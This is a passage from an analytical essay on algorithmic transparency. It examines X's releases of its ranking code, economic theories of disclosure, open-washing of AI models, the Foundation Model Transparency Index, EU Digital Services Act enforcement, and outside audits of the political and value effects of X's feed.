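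Complaints about omissions can go too far. A former Twitter executive told Robison that opening the algorithm without the training data was "completely dishonest", but also said that Twitter couldn't possibly publish that data. By this standard every release would be dishonest, even one that gave the public its first look at a major platform's ranking formula, and companies would do better to publish nothing. A fairer test is whether people can use a release to answer the questions that the company says it answers.

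### Seeing a system and governing it

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford examine the idea behind most calls for openness, that observing a system lets people understand it and so hold its operator to account. They describe ten limits to this ideal, several of which apply directly to published code.

People can often see a system without understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, its engineers had complete access to the design and still couldn't say exactly where the problem arose. An outsider reading published files would have known less than the engineers did. Ananny and Crawford think people learn how a complex system works by changing its parts and watching what happens, much as children learn from building blocks.

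Understanding a system doesn't give people the power to change it. Exposure works through shame, which some companies can tolerate. Ananny and Crawford give the example of data brokers, which trade in personal information and have survived years of demands for transparency. If bad conduct continues after it is exposed, the public may become more cynical.

A company can also hide important information by publishing a lot of unimportant information with it. Ananny and Crawford mention an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them on hundreds of reams of paper. This tactic is probably weaker now than it was in 2018, because a language model can search a large codebase in minutes. But because companies can still use it, the size of X's August release isn't evidence of how much important information X disclosed.

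Finally, openness can leave individuals to do work they are badly placed to do. For example, Keith Coleman suggested that X's users give the code and their account data to a language model. Each user has to find the files, judge whether the answer is right and decide what to do about it, and a user who finds a fault has no way to make X fix it.

Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system rather than inside it, at how code, data, people and institutions work together. This proposal is much vaguer than their criticism. It doesn't specify what a regulator should examine first, or who should do the examining.

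The Swiss voting system is a partial counterexample, because reading its code led to understanding and then to action. But that system followed rules written by people, whereas X's feed depends on what a neural network has learned. The Swiss government could also block the voting system from being used. Ananny and Crawford accept that access to code may be necessary for accountability, but they argue against expecting publication to be enough.

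*Transparent to whom?* (2018) makes the related argument that nobody can hold an algorithm to account unless a critical audience examines what its operator discloses. Followers looking for ways to get more views are not a very critical audience.

### When silence looks bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a more hopeful argument in 1981. If customers expect a company with good news to publish it, they will treat silence as bad news, so nearly every company will disclose even if no law requires it.

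Suppose four platforms score 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100 for how fairly they treat users' posts. Each platform knows its own score, but users know only the four scores, not which platform has which. If no platform publishes its score, users assume each has the average, 50. The platforms with 80 and 60 therefore gain by publishing proof of their scores. Users then know that the two silent platforms have 40 and 20, so they assume 30 for each. The platform with 40 now gains by publishing too, and users can then infer that the last platform has 20 even if it publishes nothing.

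The argument fails if users can't check the scores. The worst platform can announce a score of 80 as easily as the best one. Sensible users will ignore the announcements and go back to assuming that every platform scores 50, so the fairest platform gets no credit. X has the same problem when it says that its published code matches its live feed. That may be true, but X could say it just as easily if it were false.

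Disclosure can also fail if companies choose which parts to reveal. Suppose that platform A's code scores 80 and its trained model 20, while platform B scores 60 for both. A publishes only its code, and B publishes everything. A user who judges only what is published will prefer A, although B has the better average, 60 to 50. A warier user would assume the worst about A's model, but companies can have good reasons for withholding information. A platform whose model might reveal users' private behaviour would keep it secret whether or not it was fair, so users can't conclude much from the secrecy.

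Many people also don't notice what is missing. Suppose that four users in five overlook a missing score and assume it is 50, while the fifth works out that the silent platforms average 30. The average user then gives a silent platform 46 (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30). The platform with 40 now does better by staying silent, and the platform with 20 gains even more, so only the two fairest platforms publish.

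Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found this pattern in a laboratory game (*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, 2021). One player saw a number and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but couldn't lie. The first players mostly showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many of the second players guessed too high when they saw nothing. Repeated feedback made them more sceptical. X's users seldom get such feedback, because nobody tells them later what was in a missing file.

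### X's code and its research data

The complaint that Twitter's release was a distraction rests on the company's decision in 2023 to start charging researchers for data. For years Twitter had given academics and journalists free access to posts through its API, a channel that lets outside programs request data. According to CSMaP, researchers could collect more than 3 million posts a day, or about 90 million a month. Twitter's new plans started at $42,000 a month for 50 million. About half of the center's dozens of projects relied on Twitter data, including work on bots and on foreign influence campaigns during elections.

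The center was losing its own access, so it had a stake in the dispute, but its main point holds. An outsider who reads that the feed rewards replies still needs a large sample of posts to find out how that rule affects what the feed shows, and Twitter priced most researchers out of such samples just as it published the code.

Musk had been promising to open the algorithm since before he bought the company, so this timing doesn't show that Twitter released the code as a distraction. Still, researchers could now read part of the program but had lost most of their means of testing it, so they could probably find out less about Twitter in the summer of 2023 than a year earlier.

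On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in the first such decision under the Digital Services Act (Associated Press, *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*, 2025). Bellissens (2026) lists the Commission's three grounds in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission considered X's blue checkmark misleading because it suggested that X had verified an account. It also found fault with X's public archive of advertisements and with how X treated researchers who asked for public data.

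On the third ground, Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* reports that X set narrow rules on who could apply, reviewed applications slowly and imposed tight quotas. X also blocked researchers from scraping (automatically collecting) public pages.

None of the three grounds for the fine concerned the ranking code, so when X published its new system in January 2026, about six weeks later, the release could not have fixed anything the Commission had fined it for. If X hoped to placate regulators with the release, as heise online suggested, it was not offering what they had asked for.

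X replies that no rival publishes as much. Musk has repeatedly described X as the most open platform about how it ranks posts, according to Social Media Today. In January he called the algorithm "dumb" but said people could at least watch X improve it. heise online agreed that X had disclosed more than other social networks, though not enough for outsiders to verify how the feed treats posts. The smaller network Mastodon publishes all its software, but its main feed is chronological, so it has much less ranking to explain.

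The reply is partly fair. Critics who attack X for publishing some of its ranking code, and ignore larger rivals that publish almost none, give every platform a reason to stay silent. X's rivals weren't clearly better on research data, either. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data. But knowing that Facebook is more secretive doesn't help users judge whether X treats their posts fairly.

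The August 2026 release includes coefficients and filters, which greatly weakens the complaint about omissions. X is also testing a tool that lets a random group of users with accounts at least a year old download their labels from the past month, Social Media Today reports. These users can check their own suspicions without reading code, although they have to trust that X's list is complete. But the release still lacks the production model, and without a report from the promised reviewers, the complaint that nobody can verify that the published code matches the system X runs is as strong as it was in July.

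European regulators have partly addressed the complaint about research data. In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan for complying with the Digital Services Act. X agreed to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster, stop forbidding them to scrape, and improve its advertising archive, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit the results of an independent audit.

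The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, judged the plan insufficient in June, partly because of its audit measures. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points that X must consider. X could carry out the plan and still not satisfy the national regulators.

X also appealed in February to have the original decision annulled, and the July agreement doesn't stop the case, according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026). In September the American government applied to join the case on X's side, as the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026) announced. Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, quote a spokesman saying the Commission was ready to defend its position in court. If researchers regain free access, it will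 be because of a legal order that X is still fighting, so their access will be weak evidence of X's own commitment to openness.

### Open-washing

Companies that publish language models face a similar charge, called open-washing, which means describing a model as open or open source while withholding parts that those terms imply. Meta called its Llama models open source, although it didn't publish their training data and their licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

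*Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) examined more than 45 systems whose makers presented them as open, and rated each on 14 features, including its training data, code, weights, documentation and licence. Many were "open weight" at best. The paper recommends judging openness by degrees, feature by feature, because a company can otherwise point to one open feature and call the whole model open.

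They also describe a financial reason to use the word loosely. The European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork, so a broad definition of open source saves companies work. They say many providers withhold information about training data to escape scrutiny. Outsiders can't always tell why a company withholds it, and even a company with no wish to mislead anyone would say little about its data if it feared copyright lawsuits.

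In *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (2024), David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West accept that open models can be easier to examine, reuse and adapt. But they argue that even the most open model doesn't spread power widely, because a few large companies control the computing power, data and labour needed to build a rival. Those companies can then cite openness as a reason not to regulate them.

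This is a good reply to Mark Zuckerberg's argument that open models put AI in many hands. It matters less for inspection, because the researchers who found censorship in DeepSeek's weights didn't need to be able to build a competitor.

### What open-weight developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much 13 AI companies disclosed about their leading models. Companies earned one point for each of 100 pieces of information they disclosed, such as the main sources of training data or the number of people using a model. Five had released their model's weights. The table gives those five companies' total scores and the share of points they earned on three subjects. It also gives averages for the other eight companies, calculated from the published scores.

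| Developer | Total score | How it got its data | What the data contains | How people use the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 0% |
| Average of eight companies with closed models | 35 | 18% | 5% | 28% |

The five open-weight developers average 50 points, well ahead of the others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are much more widely used, average 30. These three disclosed slightly more about their data than the companies with closed models did. Each earned one of the five points for what the data contains, by stating how much data it had used. They earned no points for disclosing how people use their models.

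Giving weights away doesn't excuse the zeros, even though a company can't see what other people do with them. Wan and colleagues gave points to companies that said they lacked a piece of information and named who had it. IBM also publishes its weights, and it scored 80%. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also run their own chatbots, so they have some usage figures they could publish.

The three top scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and the closed-model company Writer, sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know about training data because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products on it. This fits the economists' argument, which works best when customers notice what companies leave out. Amazon is an exception, since it also sells to businesses but scored only 39.

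xAI tied for last place with 14 points. It shared no information about its training data or its model's risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Yet xAI had won praise in May 2025 for publishing Grok's system prompts, which are worth one point. A prompt is the easiest thing for the public to read, so publishing it can make a company seem much more open than it is.

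Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Disclosure may have declined less than that, because 55 of the 100 items were new and several others were stricter. A clearer sign of decline is that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on themselves, down from 74%.

The index scores companies on what they disclose about themselves rather than on how well outsiders can study their models. Publishing a model's weights earns one point, the same as publishing a chart of the staff who built it. DeepSeek's score of 32 therefore reflects the company's secrecy about itself far more than the usefulness of its published weights, which let researchers measure the model's censorship and weak security.

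### Questions that separate theatre from partial disclosure

A partial release can be worth having even if the answers to some of these questions are disappointing.

1. **What can somebody find out now that they couldn't before?** X's August release told users how labels limit a post's reach. The January formula told them that X counts a report against a post, which they would probably have guessed.
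2. **Does the company list what it withheld, and do its reasons hold up?** Privacy is a good reason for X to withhold its trained model. Security was a weaker reason for removing the coefficients, since X published them seven months later.
3. **Can outsiders confirm that the published version is the one in use?** They can if they run DeepSeek's weights themselves, but not if they use X's feed.
4. **Can outsiders examine more in total than they could a year earlier?** This question catches a company that publishes code while it closes off data, as Twitter did in 2023.
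5. **Can anyone who finds a fault make the company respond?** In Switzerland the government could. X's critics can embarrass the company and European regulators can fine it, but no reader of the code can make X change a line.

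## Disclosure that outsiders can use

Social Media Today reported that when X published its filter code in August 2026, the company said people should be able to find out for themselves whether it was limiting their reach, whether the system was fair and why they saw particular posts. People can only partly answer each question from the code. The other information they need depends on who they are and what they want to know.

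| Who is asking | Question | What they can learn from X's code | What else they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Why did so few people see my post? | Which labels limit a post's reach, and how | The labels on that post and the model's predictions for it |
| A researcher | What does the feed do to its readers? | Which reactions X rewards | A comparison with similar people who use a different feed |
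| A regulator | Did X follow a legal rule? | How the program handles each kind of case | Records of what X did, and the power to demand them |

### Label reports for users

X released a tool called "Under the Hood" on the same day as the code. The tool gives users a report on the labels X put on their posts and account in the previous calendar month. To get one, users need an account at least a year old and at least ten posts in that month. X first offered the tool to a random test group. By November, popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026) described it as available to all free and paid users who met those conditions.

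The first reports were JSON files, a format for passing data between programs. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticizes them for giving users mostly aggregate statistics in a raw file. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) reproduces one of these files. The blogger, who had already built an unofficial shadowban detector, posted 383 times in July 2026. X labelled two of those posts (0.52%) as possible spam and hid them from recommendations to non-followers. It put no labels on the account itself.

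The author could now see that X had limited the reach of two posts, but not which two or what had made them look like spam. X generated the report on 8 August, so the information about early July was more than five weeks old.

X has since added some of what was missing. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares more insight into penalties impacting post reach* that in September X began showing whether it had limited a post because of a local law, and in which country it had withheld the post. Since 30 October the tool has also listed the individual posts that received a label, but only if fewer than 5% of the user's posts that month received it.

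That limit excludes many of the people with the most reason to look. Someone who posts 100 times and gets the same label on six posts can't see which six. Someone who posts 20 times or fewer can never see a labelled post, because one post in 20 is 5%. Roboin Blog suspected that X was withholding details to prevent abuse, and spammers would certainly want a list of the posts X had caught. But X could reduce that risk by delaying the list, and the reports already come weeks late.

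A report with no labels doesn't prove that X didn't demote a user's posts, since the ranking model can score a post low without labeling it. Clayton Bax, who read the August code for Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, found another gap. When X's spam system gives a reply a ranking score of zero, it normally labels the reply too. If the reply comes from a government account or one with a high reputation score, the system skips the label but still records the zero. If the tool reports only labels, these accounts' reports wouldn't show the demotion, though most users would get the label. Bax hadn't seen a report and couldn't tell how often this happens.

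The reports also can't show whether X runs the code it published, because X generates them itself. Several commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* questioned whether it does.

X once planned to notify users when it had labelled their accounts. In September 2023 one of its designers showed mock-ups of the notification, which Fortune (2023) described. Users who clicked on it would have read that their account might contain sensitive media and that X might leave it out of feeds and search results. They could have understood this without reading code or downloading anything. European users have a similar legal right under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to give a clear and specific reason when they restrict a post's visibility. Bax points out that this includes demotion.

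### An experiment on political opinions

Outsiders can study how a feed affects people without reading its code. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used that choice to run an experiment without X's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

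The polling company YouGov recruited American users. The team randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the surveys before and after. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed, so the team could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithm | Stayed on algorithm | Switched to chronological |
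|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities that match Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on all three political questions. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They didn't become more likely to call themselves Republicans or more hostile to the other party. Switching the algorithm off had no clear effect on political attitudes, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out an opposite shift of the same size.

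Some participants also ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11.3%, compared with 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5%).

The team concludes that the algorithm's influence lasts after people stop using it, but nobody in the experiment switched it on and then off again. The team bases this conclusion on two other results. People who switched the algorithm off kept their views, and people who switched it on started following more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Among the few who ran the extension at the end, those who had switched the algorithm on had about 60% more posts from conservative accounts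 in their chronological feed.

This explanation is plausible, but another is that people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves react more strongly to the algorithm than people who had never changed the default. The team adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but couldn't rule out differences in personality. A direct test would be to turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people, and survey them again months later.

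The main result also rests on a fairly small group, the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed. Most participants' compliance was self-reported, and 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. X has replaced the ranking system since 2023, so the experiment can't show which way today's feed pushes people.

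Outsiders can also test rankings that X doesn't offer. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in volunteers' feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. People who saw fewer of these posts felt more than two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. X could use this result to change its feed, whereas a comparison with the chronological feed can't show which part of the algorithm to fix.

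### A study of values and replies

The second outside audit was published in August 2026. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) measured whether posts clashed with their readers' values. News coverage described it as a study of "ragebait", or posts that provoke anger, which is slightly different because a post can conflict with somebody's values without making them angry.

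In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected their "For You" and "Following" feeds, and completed a questionnaire on 19 values, including humility and hedonism. The researchers scored the posts on the same values and compared the two feeds. The accounts people followed mostly reflected their values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with those values.

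The researchers write in Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike* that the algorithm was most likely to promote posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe, and to demote posts about caring for people or protecting nature. The content it amplified was more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans.

The researchers think replies are the main cause. People mostly liked and reposted things they agreed with, but often replied to posts that clashed with their values. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from the far more common likes, so someone who argues with a post would get more posts like it.

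The study was observational, so it can't prove that Democrats' replies caused the gap between the parties. If X's algorithm favoured posts about tradition and order for everybody, its choices would also clash more with Democrats' values, even if it learned nothing from replies. In their article, the researchers attribute the gap to Democrats' replies, but Epstein told 404 Media that he would need more research to explain it and that X might simply have more right-wing content.

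X can test the explanation and may have done so. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, responded to the coverage by saying that the model's predictions of replies had been the largest cause of ragebait. He said that the month before, X had made predicted replies to friends' posts count fifteen times as much, and that this had cut ragebait roughly tenfold. His account supports the researchers' explanation and comes from someone who could see the internal figures. But he gave no data or definition of ragebait, and outsiders would have to collect feeds again to check the improvement.

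### Researchers' right to data

Both teams relied on volunteers willing to install software, which limited what they could study. Only 784 of the 6,043 people who finished Gauthier and colleagues' first survey ran the extension, about 13%. The extension also worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, so it missed what people saw on their phones.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from very large platforms, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. Both are for studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or public health.

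The first covers data that anyone can see on the platform, such as public posts and their like counts. Researchers ask the platform directly and can work for a non-profit group instead of a university. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give the group Democracy Reporting International such data to study Germany's upcoming election. X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was resolved. The EU fined X that December, partly over access to such data, and X's promised improvements aren't due until January 2027.

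The second covers data the public can't see. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which for X is Ireland's. The regulator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask the regulator to change the request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

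Detailed rules for this second route took effect only on 29 October 2025, and neither of the two audits used it. It could eventually provide data that volunteers can't, such as the results of any experiment X has run on how much its subscriber multiplier increases reach, if the project concerned a risk in the EU. A user who wants to know why one post did badly has no right to data under Article 40.

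Regulators can demand more than published code. In January 2025 the European Commission demanded internal documents about X's recommendation system, although the 2023 code had been public for almost two years. On 26 January 2026, six days after X published its new system, the Commission extended its investigation to how X manages the risks of its recommendations. Published code may help the investigators, but they can't use it to find out what X's managers knew or which risks they considered.

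### People who read on the public's behalf

Few users will read a research paper or apply for data, so most depend on auditors, journalists, universities and public bodies to do this and report the results plainly. They have skills and time that users lack, and can get access that a company would never give everybody. They can also press for answers. X didn't reply to 404 Media's questions about the ragebait study, but Bier's public response to the coverage was more informative than anything a user could have found in the coefficients alone.

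The public then has to trust the intermediary, as O'Neill warned, and intermediaries make mistakes. Nature Asia's press release on Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), says the effects "are shown to persist" after people return to a chronological feed, but the paper's abstract says only that the results "suggest" this. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes the same sentence from the abstract but leaves out "These results suggest that". Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says its researchers randomly selected 715 users. The paper, as 404 Media quotes it, describes a recruited sample that matched the population on ethnicity, gender and party, which is weaker than random selection. None of these mistakes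 changes the main finding, but a reader who saw only the summaries would be too confident in it.

Some intermediaries have a closer connection to the company. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, the most widely shared summary of X's August code came from Grok Bot and carried the label "Made with AI". The summary may be accurate, but people who used it to check up on X were relying on another of Musk's products.

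An intermediary that stays independent of a company can also have less access to its data. In 2020 Meta worked with academics on a large study of Facebook and Instagram, which found that switching off the algorithm had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Meta's cooperation gave the researchers data that outsiders couldn't collect, but it also gave readers reason to wonder whether Meta had influenced the study. Gauthier and colleagues avoided that doubt by working without X's cooperation, but they had a smaller sample and had to rely on most participants' own reports of which feed they used.

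The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the same firm can't audit a platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules help, but the platform still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again. Government testers don't need the platform's money, but they may have political aims, as CAISI does when it compares Chinese models with American ones.

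Users can't remove these conflicts, but they can rely less on any one intermediary if others can repeat the work, because two teams that don't share a sponsor are unlikely to make the same mistake in a sponsor's favor. Gauthier and colleagues registered their plans in advance. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, an audit of Twitter's feed with 806 users in February 2023, was also preregistered, and its team said they would share their materials with other researchers.

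### Using code to explain an audit

Published code is most useful after somebody has measured an effect and wants to know what caused it. Epstein and colleagues found that replies had an outsized influence although they were only 6.8% of interactions. The coefficients Twitter published in 2023, which *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists, suggest how that could happen. A reply counted for 13.5 points and a like for 0.5. Suppose that the model predicts people's behaviour correctly on average, and that every interaction other than a reply is a like. Then out of every 100 interactions:

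replies: 6.8 × 13.5 = 91.8 points

likes: 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6 points

Replies would supply about two thirds of the points. This is a rough estimate, because people also repost and X may have changed the coefficients before the study began in autumn 2024. With the August 2026 coefficient of 5 points per reply, replies would supply 34 points and likes would still supply 46.6. So the formula may now give arguments less weight than it did, though a reply still counts ten times as much as a like.

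The code is much less help with the experiment on political opinions. No one has found a rule in it that promotes conservative posts. If the ranking model learned to favour them because they got more replies or likes, the preference would be in its weights, which X hasn't published.

Readers of code can also tell regulators what to ask for. Bax found that X's program keeps a count of how often it skips a spam label because the author is a government account or has a high reputation score. X hasn't published that number, but a regulator who knows it exists can demand it.

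Testing Bier's claim about ragebait requires both kinds of evidence. Programmers can search the published code for a fifteenfold boost to predicted replies to friends' posts. If they find one, researchers would still have to compare feeds from before and after the change to see whether people get less ragebait.
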